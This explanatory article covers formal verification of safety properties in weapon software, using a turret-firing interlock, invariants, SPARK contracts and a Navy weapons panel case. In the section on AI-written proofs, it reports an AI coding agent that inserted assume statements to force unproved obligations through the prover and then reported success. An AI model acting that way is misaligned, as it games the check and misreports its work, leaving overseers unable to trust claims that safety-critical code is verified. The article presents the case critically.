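# Formal verification of safety properties in autonomous and AI-enabled weapon software

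## What formal verification is and why it is considered for weapon software

Formal verification uses mathematical proof or exhaustive automatic search to show that a program, or a model of it, satisfies a stated property. For example, a gun on a motorised turret might be required not to fire while the turret is rotating. Engineers could test the gun many times and watch for a violation. To verify the requirement formally, they would describe the control software and its surroundings mathematically and show that no sequence of events in that description leads to a shot while the turret is rotating.

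The turret rule comes from *The Status of Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEV&V) of Autonomous Systems* (Haugh, Sparrow and Tate, 2018), a short survey for the Institute for Defense Analyses, which does research for the US Department of Defense. The survey covers formal methods, among other topics. Formal methods include formal verification as well as mathematical techniques for writing requirements and designing software. The field dates back to the 1960s, according to *Formal Methods in Industry* (ter Beek, Chapman and colleagues).

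### Tests and proofs

A test runs the software on chosen inputs. If a crew presses the trigger 500 times while the turret rotates and the gun never fires, the rule against firing during rotation held in those 500 cases. But the software might read the motion sensor, find the turret at rest, and release the shot 20 milliseconds later. If a command to turn arrives in that interval, the gun will fire while the turret is turning. The crew will discover this fault only if someone happens to send the command within those 20 milliseconds.

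Faults that depend on the order and timing of events occur in real software. *Software is Infrastructure* (Bernardi, Francalanza and colleagues, 2025) describes one at Amazon, which engineers found by building a mathematical model of a protocol for copying data between servers. The error took 35 steps to appear, and code review and quality testing had missed it.

More testing helps, but slowly. If *n* independent trials resemble real use and none of them fails, the true failure rate *p* is below about 3/*n* with 95 per cent confidence (solve (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 for small *p*). A thousand trials without a failure rule out rates above roughly 3 in 1,000, and ruling out rates above one in a million takes about three million such trials. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024) points out that, for a requirement such as fewer than one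 accident per million hours of driving, the unverified system would have to be fielded for a long time just to collect the data.

A proof instead establishes whether a mathematical description of the system (M) satisfies a property (φ), as ter Beek and colleagues set out. The answer is a yes or no that covers every behaviour of M, with no probability attached. A proof attempt would reveal the 20-millisecond gap as long as M allows a command to arrive at any moment.

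The proof establishes the result only for M. If M treats the turret as stopping instantly, but the real turret coasts for half a second after the motor cuts out, the gun can break the rule even though the proof is correct. Leahy and colleagues note that for many complex systems, engineers can formally verify only a model. Tests are still needed because a few firings of the real gun would probably reveal the coasting, which a proof about M cannot do. Ter Beek and colleagues, who advocate formal methods, also regard testing and proof as complementary.

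### Models, states and properties

A check or proof runs on a model, which is a mathematical description of the system and its surroundings. A very small model of the gun might have three yes-or-no variables (the operator is pressing the trigger, the turret is rotating, the weapon is firing) and rules for how they may change. The state space is the set of all possible combinations of the variables' values, here 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. The task is to show that the gun can never reach the two states in which the weapon fires while the turret rotates. Adding the turret's bearing in whole degrees increases the number of states from 8 to 2,880.

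The specification is the precise statement of what the software must and must not do. "Cannot fire while rotating" is not yet precise enough, because it leaves open whether a turret that drifts a tenth of a degree per second in the wind counts as rotating, and whether "fire" means the electrical signal to the gun or the round leaving the barrel. Someone has to decide this before anything can be proved, and ter Beek and colleagues warn that this step can be very hard because requirements in ordinary language are so often vague or incomplete.

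One of the two main techniques is model checking, which automatically searches a model's reachable states for a violation of a property. For the gun, the tool would either confirm the turret rule or return a counterexample, a sequence of steps that ends in a violation. For example, the turret is at rest, the trigger is pressed, a turn command is received, and the shot is released. The user needs to supply only the model and the property. However, the search can exhaust the computer's memory, and many model checkers do not accept variables with an unlimited range of values.

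Theorem proving means building a logical proof, which a computer checks, that a property holds. It can handle infinitely many states, so an engineer could use it to show that the firing circuit stays open at every non-zero turning speed, treating speed as a real number instead of a handful of steps. It requires more of its users, though the tools automate some of the work. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Luckcuck, 2021) cites a proof by Mitsch and colleagues that a ground rover will not collide with fixed or moving obstacles, in which the theorem prover completed 85 per cent of the steps automatically.

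The properties come in two kinds. Brooker and Desai's *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS* describes safety as "nothing bad happens" and liveness as "something good eventually happens". The turret rule is a safety property, and a recording of one shot from a moving turret is enough to refute it. A liveness property for the same gun would be that it eventually fires once the turret has stopped and the operator keeps the trigger pressed. No finite recording can refute that, because the shot might still come after the recording ends.

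A specification usually needs both. A gun that never fires at all satisfies the turret rule perfectly.

Haugh and colleagues' second example property is that "the course-of-action selector can never get into an infinite loop". Despite the word "never", this is a liveness property, because it requires the selector, the part that decides what the weapon does next, to eventually produce an answer. A guarantee of an eventual answer is not much use in combat, so a designer would more likely require one within, say, 200 milliseconds. That version is a safety property, because a single late answer violates it.

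### Where formal methods are in regular use

Railways have the longest record of using formal methods. The European standard for railway software highly recommends them for functions at the two highest safety levels, and ter Beek and colleagues report that engineers used one of them, the B method, to analyse a signalling system that now runs on about 100 metro lines. Bernardi and colleagues report that Airbus replaced traditional unit tests of safety-critical flight code with proofs, beginning with programs for the A400M, A380 and A350. Amazon's cloud division has made formal modelling part of its development work. Brooker and Desai list storage, database and computing services whose teams use it to check their designs.

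The armed forces have funded much of this research but have been slower to adopt it. Albon (2025), in *DARPA touts ‘formal methods’ for nipping cyber disasters in the bud*, reported that the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) was still pushing for wider military adoption of its tools in February 2025. According to DARPA's *Formal Methods Examples*, adoption has been slow partly because the tools could handle only very small systems for decades and still require expertise that most software developers lack.

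### Why autonomous weapons raise the stakes

Testers of conventional weapons have relied on the operator's training and common sense. For example, a gunner who sees the turret swinging does not pull the trigger. Haugh and colleagues argue that autonomy moves many such routine decisions from the operator to complex software, in systems where a mistake can mean a wrong target. They expect many defence applications to require that very damaging events be very unlikely, and say that conventional statistical test design cannot provide that assurance when the state space is extremely large and highly nonlinear.

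The 3/*n* calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use, and an opponent will try to create conditions unlike those on the test range. The survey's example is an attacker who uses physical illusions to repeatedly trigger an unmanned aircraft's collision avoidance. A situation that would arise by chance once in a million hours can arise every day if an opponent has learned how to cause it. A proof that covers every input the model allows does not depend on how often each input occurs, which seems to be the best reason for wanting one for a weapon.

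How much of the weapon such a proof can cover depends on the kinds of software in it. Haugh and colleagues divide the autonomous functions into perception, reasoning and selection. Perception turns sensor signals into statements about the world, such as "armoured vehicle, 1,400 metres, north-east". Reasoning builds those statements into a picture of the situation and corrects it. Selection chooses a course of action. The controllers sit beneath all three functions and are the software that turns the turret, arms the weapon and fires it.

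Controllers are normally ordinary code that programmers wrote and an engineer can read and reason about. Perception, at least where it has to recognise objects in images, is normally a learned component such as a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training data. Haugh and colleagues note that such a component has no procedural logic to trace. A designer can either write reasoning and selection as explicit rules or train them, and the choice greatly affects what anyone can later prove.

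Luckcuck argues that high-level decisions should follow explicit rules and that learned components should not directly control anything that moves. His evidence that this is workable includes a study in which Webster and colleagues checked a pilotless aircraft's decision-making program against a formal version of the UK's Rules of the Air. He concedes that such checks assume the sensors are correct. An aircraft can obey every rule about giving way and still hit a plane that its perception software failed to report.

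In this division, the turret rule belongs to the controllers and the infinite-loop rule to selection. Both properties are modest in that neither depends on whether the weapon has recognised its target correctly.

### Two ways to use formal methods, and three limits

Haugh and colleagues distinguish two ways of applying formal methods to an autonomous system. Engineers can verify some properties of a finished program, or they can use formal methods as a design and development process, in which they state the properties first and then produce software to satisfy them. Haugh and colleagues claim that the design process "can assure much more about the behavior of the software". They add that developers mostly use it for complex safety-critical or security-critical systems and for expensive one-off projects such as deep space probes.

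The survey gives little argument for that claim, but a more recent military case shows why it is plausible. *Applying Formal Methods Tools to an Electronic Warfare Codebase (Experience report)* (Li, Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes how a research group at the arms manufacturer BAE Systems applied formal tools to existing C++ code for electronic warfare, as part of a DARPA programme to make such tools usable by ordinary engineers. Model checking was of little use, because models existed for only some components and the group found no tool that could derive them from the code. Proving custom properties was also hard, because the provers needed a statement of what each function must do, and nobody had written these down in a usable form. The existing requirements described only the system as a whole. One prover needed seven lines of annotation for a five-line loop that adds the numbers from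 0 to 9.

So the group turned mostly to automatic analysers that look for generic defects, such as reading past the end of an array or two threads blocking each other. These produced more than 160,000 warnings, about 40,000 of them in library code the team had not written. On one small file with several known bugs, one formal analyser reported nothing, another gave a single warning, and a third gave 17 but missed a memory leak.

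This is one team's experience with one codebase, and there was no parallel project built formally from the start, so it cannot show how much more assurance that approach would have provided. It does show that when nobody has stated a rule like the turret rule in a form that a tool can use, tools can check only for faults that would be faults in any program.

Analysis of finished software has also become much more powerful since 2018. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company, working with the firm Theorem, used its language model Claude to prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 existing open-source libraries written by ordinary developers. Such work historically took years of expert effort. The result suggests that proofs about finished software need not stay small or rare. It is weaker evidence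 against the survey's ranking of the two approaches, because a security property of a library is closer to the absence of a generic defect than to a rule about when a particular gun may fire.

Haugh and colleagues then name three limits on the state of the art as they saw it in 2018. They ran no experiments and give no system sizes or case histories for any of the three, so the list is more useful as the source of this framing of the problem than as evidence that the limits hold.

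Formal methods scaled only within "fairly tight bounds", they wrote, whether a project's size is measured by development effort or by its state space.

Formal methods cannot assure every property a developer might want, and assuring a property may reduce performance. For example, the turret rule requires the gun to wait until the turret is completely at rest, so it cannot take shots that would have been possible while the turret was moving slowly.

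Formal methods are rigid because any change to a system developed with them risks invalidating the proofs, unless the developers apply the methods again to the new specification. As worded, this limit applies to the design process that the survey favours, but a proof about finished software is hardly safer if someone edits that software.

Some behaviour will always be impossible to prove formally, so Haugh and colleagues also list combining formal methods with testing and with monitoring the system while it runs as an open research question.

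## Writing the turret rule as a formula and designing a controller that obeys it

An engineer writing the turret rule as a formula needs a yes-or-no variable for firing and another for rotating, and must decide what physical quantity each represents.

### What "rotating" and "fire" mean

"Rotating" could mean that the controller is driving the motor, that a speed sensor on the turret reads above zero, or that the turret is moving at all. These conditions stop being true at different times at the end of every turn. If the turret coasts for half a second after the motor cuts out, a rule about the motor command allows a shot half a second too early. A rule about the sensor reading follows the physical motion more closely, but sensors are noisy and seldom read exactly zero. The engineer therefore also has to choose a threshold for treating the turret as stopped, perhaps a reading below 0.05 degrees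 per second for a tenth of a second.

Heitmeyer's *Formal Methods for Specifying, Validating, and Verifying Requirements* (2007) describes a method from the US Naval Research Laboratory in which engineers list the monitored variables, which the system measures, separately from the controlled variables, which it sets. They also separate the constraints that physics imposes from the behaviour they require of the software. For the turret, the speed reading is a monitored variable and the motor command is a controlled one. Coasting is a physical constraint that the software must account for.

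"Fire" is just as ambiguous, since it could mean the operator pulling the trigger, the firing circuit closing, or the shot leaving the barrel. Karayumak (2011), in *Modeling and Stabilization Control of a Main Battle Tank*, describes what happens between trigger and muzzle: the electronics set off the primer, the charge burns, and the shot travels the length of the barrel. The delay depends on the ammunition, and his simulations assume 10 milliseconds. A turret turning at 30 degrees per second covers 0.3 degrees in that time, which is about five metres at a range of one kilometre. A rule that covers only the trigger pull would allow the turret to start turning while the shot is still in the barrel.

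The effect of the turret rule also depends on whether rotation is measured relative to the hull or to the ground. Tanks often fire on the move, and Karayumak describes the stabilisation systems that make this possible. Gyroscopes sense the gun's motion, and the drives turn the turret against the motion of the hull so that the gun keeps pointing the same way. While the vehicle is manoeuvring, the gun is nearly still relative to the ground, but the turret turns almost constantly relative to the hull, so a rule that measured rotation against the hull would forbid it to fire the whole time.

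Tank fire-control computers therefore use a different rule, which blocks the shot unless the gun's pointing error is within a small window, typically about 0.5 milliradians, or half a metre at one kilometre. This rule also reduces how often the tank can fire. When Karayumak simulated a tank on rough ground with a much tighter window of 0.05 milliradians in both directions, the computer allowed only 31 of 100 attempts to fire.

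The turret rule suits a weapon that stops before it shoots. The controller below is for such a gun on a stationary mount. Firing on the move would need a different rule and a new proof.

Other projects have had the same difficulty with rules written for people. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a German traffic rule that a driver changing lanes to overtake must not endanger anyone behind. The researchers who formalised it had to define "endangered" in terms of positions and speeds. The study that checked a pilotless aircraft against the Rules of the Air covered three short passages from a document of about 15,000 words. Sogokon and colleagues point out that such work depends on the formula meaning the same as the original sentence. No prover can check this, because the sentence is not a mathematical object. Luckcuck describes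 a tool called FRET that helps with the writing by automatically translating requirements from a restricted form of English into logic. An engineer using FRET would still have to choose between the motor command and the speed reading.

### The rule as a formula

Suppose the engineer settles on these definitions. *Firing* is true from the moment the firing circuit closes until the shot has left the barrel. *Turning* is true while the turret moves relative to its mount faster than the threshold. The rule is then

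always, not (firing and turning)

or, in the symbols of temporal logic, □¬(firing ∧ turning). Temporal logic is a logic for statements about how a system's state changes over time, and □ is its sign for "always".

The formula still needs a liveness property beside it, to rule out the gun that never fires. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, proved that every property of a program's runs is the combination of a safety property and a liveness property. For the turret, the missing liveness half could be

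□(trigger → ◇(firing ∨ ¬trigger))

where ◇ means "eventually". Whenever the operator presses the trigger, either the gun eventually fires or the operator eventually lets go. A controller that keeps the firing circuit open forever fails this requirement.

### A first design and its fault

The obvious design has two programs running at the same time on the weapon's computer, one for the gun and one for the drive that turns the turret. Each program can be idle, checked or acting. Before the gun program moves from idle to checked, it checks that the drive program is not acting. It then moves to acting, the gun fires, and the program returns to idle. The drive program follows the same steps, but it checks the gun program and turns the turret.

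This looks safe, since neither program acts without checking the other. A model checker would start with both programs idle and work outwards. It finds two new states after one step, three more after two steps and another two after three steps. After four steps it reaches the last of the nine combinations, in which both programs are acting. The counterexample it returns is this:

| Step | Gun | Drive |
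|---|---|---|
| Start | idle | idle |
| 1. The gun program sees that the drive is not acting | checked | idle |
| 2. The drive program sees that the gun is not acting | checked | checked |
| 3. The gun fires | acting | checked |
| 4. The turret turns | acting | acting |

Both checks were correct when the programs made them, but by step 4 the drive's check is out of date because the gun has fired since. This is the same fault that left a 20-millisecond gap between reading the motion sensor and releasing the shot, but the model has no clock, so the gap here can be any length.

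Edsger Dijkstra analysed the same design in 1965, in *Cooperating sequential processes*, as a failed attempt to stop two programs from entering a "critical section" at the same time. He refused to assume anything about how fast the two programs run, because such an assumption is very hard to verify and can fail as soon as someone replaces a component with a faster one. The same reasoning applies to the argument that a clash will practically never happen because the gun program needs only a millisecond between its check and the shot.

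The same kind of fault has contributed to deaths. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) counts six known accidents between June 1985 and January 1987 in which the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses. The machine's programs coordinated through shared variables, and one program could intervene after another had tested a variable but before it had changed it. According to *Therac-25 software development and design*, the resulting race conditions played an important part in the accidents. The manufacturer's quality assurance manager had told users that the software had 2,700 hours of testing, but he later clarified that he meant 2,700 hours of use.

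Dijkstra tried several repairs. In one, each program raises a flag before it checks the other's flag, and waits if the other flag is up. With this rule, the turret can never reach a state in which both programs act. But if both flags go up before either program checks, both programs wait forever, and the weapon can neither fire nor turn. In another version, a program that finds the other flag up lowers its own and tries again. The two can still block each other if they retry in step. Dijkstra compared this to two people who try to call each other back after losing the connection, though two identical machines might not sort it out after a few attempts as people do.

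The Dutch mathematician Th. J. Dekker found the first correct solution. It adds a variable that determines which program's turn it is when both try to proceed. It requires only that the computer handle accesses to a shared variable one at a time, so that a program reads either the old value or the new one.

### One lock, taken in a single step

Modern processors also offer instructions that read a variable and change it in one indivisible step, which makes a simpler design possible. The two programs share a single variable, the lock, with the values *free*, *gun* and *drive*. There are four kinds of step, and nothing can interrupt any of them:

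- **Start firing:** if the lock is free, set it to *gun* and begin firing.
- **Stop firing:** when the shot has left the barrel, end firing and set the lock to *free*.
- **Start turning:** if the lock is free, set it to *drive* and begin turning.
- **Stop turning:** when the turret is at rest, end turning and set the lock to *free*.

The model has 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations of the lock, firing and turning. Only three are reachable: everything at rest with the lock free, the gun firing with the lock at *gun*, and the turret turning with the lock at *drive*. The old counterexample fails at its second step because the lock is already taken when the drive program tries to take it.

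In real hardware, the firing circuit will not close at the instant the lock changes. A more realistic model has each program take the lock in one step and begin to act in a later one. This adds two reachable states, in which a program holds the lock but has not started to act, and the turret rule holds in all five reachable states.

### Why the rule needs a stronger invariant

A search is enough to check a model with three or five states. Proof by induction takes a little more thought, but it also works for models with far too many states to search. It requires finding an inductive invariant, which is a condition that is true at the start and that every possible step preserves. The condition therefore remains true however long the system runs.

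The turret rule is always true in the lock design, but it isn't inductive. *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 2024) explains that an inductive invariant must still hold after a step from any state that satisfies it, including states that no run of the program can reach. The turret rule holds when the gun is firing, the turret is at rest and the lock is free. From that state, the drive can take the lock and start turning the turret while the gun is firing, which breaks the rule. The real system can never reach the starting state, but the rule doesn't exclude it.

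The remedy is to prove something stronger:

(firing → lock = gun) and (turning → lock = drive)

The stronger condition requires whoever is acting to hold the lock. The turret rule allows nine of the 12 combinations, and the stronger condition allows only five of those. The four it excludes include the state that caused the problem.

The proof for the turret controller is short. It has three parts, which Howell and Kapritsos (2022) give in the university course *Formal Verification of Systems Software*: the condition holds at the start, every step preserves it, and it implies the safety property.

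- **At the start**, nothing is firing or turning, so there is nothing for either half of the condition to require.
- **Start firing** can happen only when the lock is free. The turret can't be turning at that point, because the condition would then put the lock at *drive*. After the step, the gun is firing, the lock is at *gun* and the turret is still at rest, so both halves hold.
- **Stop firing** can happen only when the gun is firing, so the lock is at *gun* and, by the same reasoning, the turret is at rest. After the step, nothing is firing or turning, and the lock can safely be free.
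- **Start turning and stop turning** work the same way with the gun and the drive exchanged.
- **The turret rule follows.** If the gun were firing while the turret turned, the lock would have to be at *gun* and at *drive* at once.

None of these steps depends on where the turret is pointing, so adding its bearing in whole degrees would raise the number of combinations from 12 to 4,320 but leave the proof unchanged.

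An engineer can guess this invariant in a minute or two, but invariants are much harder to find for larger interlocks, which are mechanisms that block one action while another is under way. Cimatti, Griggio and Redondi (2024), in *Towards the verification of a generic interlocking logic*, worked on the software that controls railway stations. They first ran a model checker on the code as configured for one station, but the model was too large, and a successful result would have applied only to that station. They then used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in prover, to prove properties of the general logic behind all stations. To find the invariants, they suggest filling in templates automatically for the simple ones and using a specialised model checker for the rest. They built their example to be representative, but it is artificial, so the approach is promising but not yet proven.

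### Releasing the lock too early

The proof depends on when the drive releases the lock. If it does so as soon as the controller issues the stop command, the gun program can take the lock and fire while the turret is still coasting. Releasing the lock then may seem natural to a programmer, because the stop command is the program's last step in the turn.

Whether the proof fails after this change depends on the definition of *turning*. If it means physical motion, the stop command leads to a state in which the turret is turning and the lock is free. This violates the second half of the invariant, so the proof fails at the step that contains the mistake. If *turning* means that the motor is on, the stop command makes it false immediately and the proof succeeds. The proof is correct under that definition, but the gun can fire while the turret is still coasting. I expect this to be the more common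 way for such a mistake to go undetected, because the program already has a variable for the motor command.

The drive should therefore keep the lock engaged until the measured speed has stayed below the threshold. Sogokon and colleagues quote a similar railway rule from the European Train Control System, under which an emergency brake command "shall not be revoked until the train has reached standstill". Such a rule relies on an accurate speed reading, and a false reading of zero would release the lock while the turret is moving.

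If the gun program frees the lock when the operator releases the trigger, the drive can start turning during the roughly 10 milliseconds before the shot leaves the barrel. The program therefore has to hold the lock for at least the longest delay of any ammunition the gun can load.

### Proving that something eventually happens

The invariant guarantees that the gun never fires while the turret turns, but not that it ever fires. Each time the turret stops, the drive program might take the lock again before the gun program can, and an operator holding the trigger could wait forever. To prevent this, the designer can give the gun priority after each turn, much as Dekker's extra variable does. The proof must also assume that the turret always eventually stops, which might not be true if a brake jams.

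The other property from Haugh and colleagues, that the course-of-action selector never loops forever, needs the same kind of argument. The property applies to a single call to the selector, since the weapon's software as a whole is supposed to keep running. Alpern and Schneider note that safety proofs use invariants and liveness proofs use well-foundedness. A well-foundedness argument usually means finding a whole number that falls with every pass through the loop and can't go below zero.

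A selector might start with 12 possible courses of action. On each pass it examines one and either returns it or discards it. Each discard leaves one fewer candidate, so the loop ends after at most 12 passes. If none is acceptable, the selector returns a default, such as holding fire.

Now suppose a programmer adds a sensible-looking feature: when the situation changes, the selector puts all 12 candidates back on the list. The count can now go up, and the proof fails. The danger is real, because with a target that keeps moving in and out of cover the selector might reload its list forever. Limiting the selector to three reloads per decision solves the problem. If *c* is the number of remaining candidates and *r* the number of remaining reloads, the quantity to watch is

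13*r* + *c*

The total 13*r* + *c* starts at 13 × 3 + 12 = 51. Discarding a candidate lowers it by 1. A reload lowers 13*r* by 13 and raises *c* by at most 12, so the total falls by at least 1. The selector therefore finishes within 51 passes, provided that each pass finishes.

A limit of 51 passes does not alone guarantee an answer within 200 milliseconds. Henzinger's *Sooner Is Safer Than Later* (1992) examines formally why adding a time limit to a requirement to answer moves it from liveness towards safety. Engineers can therefore prove the deadline with an invariant. Lamport observes that adding extra variables to a program turns any safety property into an invariant. Here the extra variable is a stopwatch that starts with each request, and the invariant is that the stopwatch reads no more than 200 milliseconds as long as the selector has not answered.

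The termination proof limits the selector to 51 passes, but proving that it meets its deadline also requires a limit on how long each pass takes. If a pass never takes longer than 3 milliseconds, the selector finishes within 153 milliseconds and meets its deadline. If a pass can take 4 milliseconds, the total can reach 204 milliseconds, so the selector still always terminates but may miss its deadline. The time per pass depends on the processor and whatever else is running on it, so the limit has to come from a separate timing analysis.

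Deadlines can also conflict with other rules. An operator might want the gun to fire within 200 milliseconds of every trigger pull, but if the turret coasts for 500 milliseconds, that deadline is incompatible with the turret rule. Ouaknine and Worrell, in *Safety Metric Temporal Logic is Fully Decidable*, proved that, for a logic that can express both "always" and "within a fixed time", an algorithm can determine whether at least one behaviour satisfies a given formula. In principle, a tool can therefore find such a conflict before anyone designs a controller, as long as the formula includes the coasting time.

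### From the design to the code

The proofs so far cover a design with three variables, but the weapon runs a program with device drivers, timers and error messages. Engineers must still show that this program does what the design does. They usually do this by refinement, adding detail to the design in stages and showing at each stage that the more detailed version still behaves like the one before. Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, proposed developing the proof together with the program in this way to make the method practical for larger programs.

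For the turret, the engineer first says how to read the design's variables off the program's:

| In the design | In the program |
|---|---|
| lock | a byte with the value 0 (free), 1 (gun) or 2 (drive) |
| firing | the firing circuit is closed, or closed too recently for the shot to have left the barrel |
| turning | the speed reading has been above the threshold within the last tenth of a second |

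Every step of the program must then either match one of the design's steps or leave all three design variables unchanged. Writing to a log file passes because it changes none of them. A program that reads the lock byte in one instruction and writes it in another fails, because the drive and the gun could both read 0 before either writes. The drive could then write 2 and start turning, and the gun could write 1. No step of the design lets the lock change from *drive* to *gun* during a turn. If every step passes, each run of the program corresponds to a run of the design, so the program obeys the turret rule too.

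Programmers can also state the required properties in the code itself. Languages and tools such as SPARK, Dafny and Verus (which works on programs in Rust) let them attach a contract to each procedure. The precondition says what must be true when the procedure starts, and the postcondition says what will be true when it ends. In SPARK, a subset of the programming language Ada, the gun's half of the lock could look like this:

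```ada
type Owner is (Free, Gun, Drive);

Lock    : Owner   := Free;
Firing  : Boolean := False;
Turning : Boolean := False;

function Inv return Boolean is
  ((if Firing then Lock = Gun) and (if Turning then Lock = Drive));

procedure Start_Firing
  with Pre  => Inv,
       Post => Inv and (if Lock'Old = Free then Firing);

procedure Start_Firing is
begin
   if Lock = Free then
      Lock   := Gun;
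      Firing := True;
   end if;
end Start_Firing;
```

`Inv` is the invariant from the proof. The procedure can rely on it as a precondition and must restore it as a postcondition. The last part of the postcondition requires the gun to be firing afterwards if the lock was free beforehand (`Lock'Old`). Without that part, a procedure that does nothing would satisfy the contract.

SPARK's analysis tool, GNATprove, turns the contract into logical formulas called proof obligations. It passes them to automatic solvers, which in effect look for values that satisfy the precondition but make the postcondition false. If no such values exist, the contract holds for every input. If the programmer had used the turret rule alone in place of `Inv`, there would be a counterexample in which the lock is free, the turret is turning, and `Start_Firing` starts the gun.

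*Development and Verification of a Flight Stack for a High-Altitude Glider* (2017) explains that GNATprove examines each procedure separately, so it never has to analyze the whole program at once. The proof of `Start_Firing` therefore assumes that nothing else runs between the test of the lock and the change to it. Because two programs share the lock, the programmer must also ensure that the drive program can't change it between those two steps. Ada has a construct for this, the protected object, which lets only one program at a time change the data inside it.

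Not all verified SPARK code has a proof of this kind. *Verifying User Interfaces using SPARK Ada* (2025), a case study of a medical syringe driver, describes a scale of assurance levels. At Stone, the code only conforms to the SPARK subset, while at Gold the tool has also verified the program's specifications and contracts. A turret controller would need Gold, because a program with no overflows or other run-time errors can still fire at the wrong moment.

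AI has made contracts and invariants much less work to write. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) had AI coding agents write security software in SPARK and prove it correct, under a human supervisor who wrote no code, contracts or proofs. GNATprove discharged 49,280 proof obligations. Philipp estimates that one encryption module took about six hours of supervision, compared with six weeks for a junior developer to build something comparable. This is a single comparison, and the proofs for most modules covered only the absence of run-time errors.

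In the software for secure remote login, an agent swapped two inputs in the formula for the encryption keys. The prover still passed every obligation, because no contract specified the order of the inputs. A test against independent software exposed the fault when the first encrypted message failed. A turret contract that defines *turning* as "the motor is on" would pass in the same way. On another occasion, an agent that could not prove some obligations inserted statements that made the prover assume them, then reported success. In the turret code, the line `pragma Assume (not Turning)` would let a faulty `Start_Firing` pass. Philipp's rules now forbid this use of the statement, but he relies on human review to enforce them.

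Engineers can also avoid writing the control code by hand. Heitmeyer's group developed a way to generate C code from a verified specification. She says this is feasible for a program's control logic and simple data types, but may not be for code that operates a physical device.

### What a proof about code takes on trust

Contract-based proofs also do not cover device code. In Philipp's project, the parts that communicate with the operating system lie outside SPARK. GNATprove checks that the rest of the program uses them according to their contracts, but it does not check their code. In the turret, the routines that read the speed sensor and close the firing circuit would probably also lie outside SPARK. If the sensor routine returns the previous reading instead of the current one, no proof that relies on its contract can be trusted.

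The proof covers the source code, but the weapon runs the machine code that a compiler produces from it. Philipp used a compiler that nobody has proved correct, and he notes that an error in it could invalidate a guarantee that holds in the source. CompCert, a compiler for C, has a machine-checked proof of correctness, but a project may have to change its language or processor to use it.

A bug in a prover could make it accept a false statement. Interactive provers such as Isabelle reduce this risk by checking every step of a proof with a small kernel, so that only the kernel has to be correct. Philipp's agents used Isabelle for two obligations that the automatic solvers could not handle, and used the solvers for the rest. The defects he describes all came from wrong or missing specifications, not from a prover or a compiler. This suggests that an engineer with limited time should spend more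 of it defining *turning* than choosing a solver.

Finally, the proof assumes that the processor reads and changes the lock in one indivisible step, as its manual specifies. The lock works only if this is true. On a computer with several processor cores, the gun program and the drive program may run on different cores, so the guarantee comes from the circuits that control access to the shared memory.

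## Keeping the number of states small enough to check: the Navy weapons control panel

The lock design for the turret has only 12 combinations of values because it leaves out almost everything else on the weapon. A fuller model might add 20 yes-or-no signals, such as whether a round is loaded, whether the safety catch is on and whether a hatch is open. Each signal doubles the number of combinations, so 20 of them multiply it by 2²⁰, or about a million, from 12 to 12.6 million. Adding the turret's bearing in whole degrees raises the total to 4.5 billion. A computer examining a million states per second could check those in 75 minutes, but with another 20 signals it would need about 150 years.

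Engineers call this multiplication state explosion. Faster hardware helps little, because doubling a computer's speed allows only one more yes-or-no variable in the same time. If the model includes the turret's speed as a real number, the number of combinations is infinite.

A search needs to visit only the states the system can reach, which may be far fewer than all the possible combinations. The more realistic version of the lock design reaches five of its 12 combinations. But nobody knows the number of reachable states in advance, and for a large system it can still be enormous. An inductive invariant avoids the search, but someone has to find the invariant. Much of the research on model checking therefore concerns ways to shrink the model or search it more efficiently.

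### A panel for launching weapons

The US Naval Research Laboratory tried several of these remedies on real weapon software in the 1990s. In *Using Abstraction and Model Checking to Detect Safety Violations in Requirements Specifications* (1998), Heitmeyer, Kirby and colleagues analysed a military contractor's draft requirements for a Weapons Control Panel. Operators use the panel's switches, lights and numeric displays to prepare one or more weapons for launch, which includes opening and closing valves and doors. The launcher is a torpedo tube and the weapon a missile, according to Heitmeyer's conference slides *Developing High Assurance Systems* (2003). Programme officials expected the software to have about 15,000 lines of code. A mistake in it could release a weapon prematurely, injure an operator or damage the weapon.

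The draft described 258 variables and was unusually precise, giving a formal statement instead of prose for most outputs. For example, the light that warns of low hydraulic pressure is on if the lamp-check switch is up or the signal for adequate oil pressure is absent. The group scanned these statements, converted them to text and edited them into the laboratory's own notation, which defines each variable in a table. After the group merged duplicates and tidied up the variables, 233 remained.

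Of the 233 variables, 174 are yes-or-no, which alone allow about 2 × 10⁵² combinations. Another 16 are real numbers, so the total is infinite. The problem is somewhat easier than these counts suggest, because a light that depends only on two switches adds no new states. But 34 of the outputs depend on what happened earlier, including those that operate the valves, doors and shutters. Many of these outputs rely on latches, variables that turn on when a signal arrives and stay on after it ends.

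The first step was an automatic consistency check, which found type errors, a few missing cases and many mismatches between the definitions and uses of variables, nearly all of them from the contractor's draft. These checks don't require a stated safety property, and they find mistakes that careful readers miss. When the laboratory ran the same tool on the requirements document for the Navy's A-7 aircraft, which two independent teams had already reviewed, it found 17 missing cases and 57 places where the document allowed two different outcomes.

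The contractor's draft also stated six safety properties in prose. Property 1 requires the software to keep the launcher's vent valve shut unless the pressure difference between weapon and launcher is within safe limits. With help from safety engineers who knew the panel, the group turned it into a formula:

if the software switches the vent valve from shut to open, then (7.7 < *a* < 15.3) or (7.7 < *b* < 15.3)

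Here *a* and *b* are the readings of two pressure sensors, in pounds per square inch (psi), in the state where the valve command has just changed. Unlike the turret rule, the formula concerns two successive states, but it is still a safety property.

The formula is also weaker than the prose. It refers to sensor readings instead of the actual pressure difference, and it allows the valve to open if even one reading is safe. If one sensor sticks at 12 psi while the real difference is 18, the software can open the valve without violating the formula.

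### Removing variables that cannot matter

The first remedy is to delete every variable that cannot affect whether the property holds. The laboratory's tool did this automatically. It started with the variables in the formula, which for Property 1 are the valve command and the two readings, then added every variable that appears in their definitions, and repeated this for each added variable until it found no new ones. For Property 1, it kept 55 variables (20 inputs, 34 internal variables and one output) and deleted the other 178.

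The other five properties depended on between 18 and 56 variables each. Heitmeyer and colleagues concluded that checking them by reading the specification would be slow and error-prone because the relevant definitions were scattered through the document and many depended on history.

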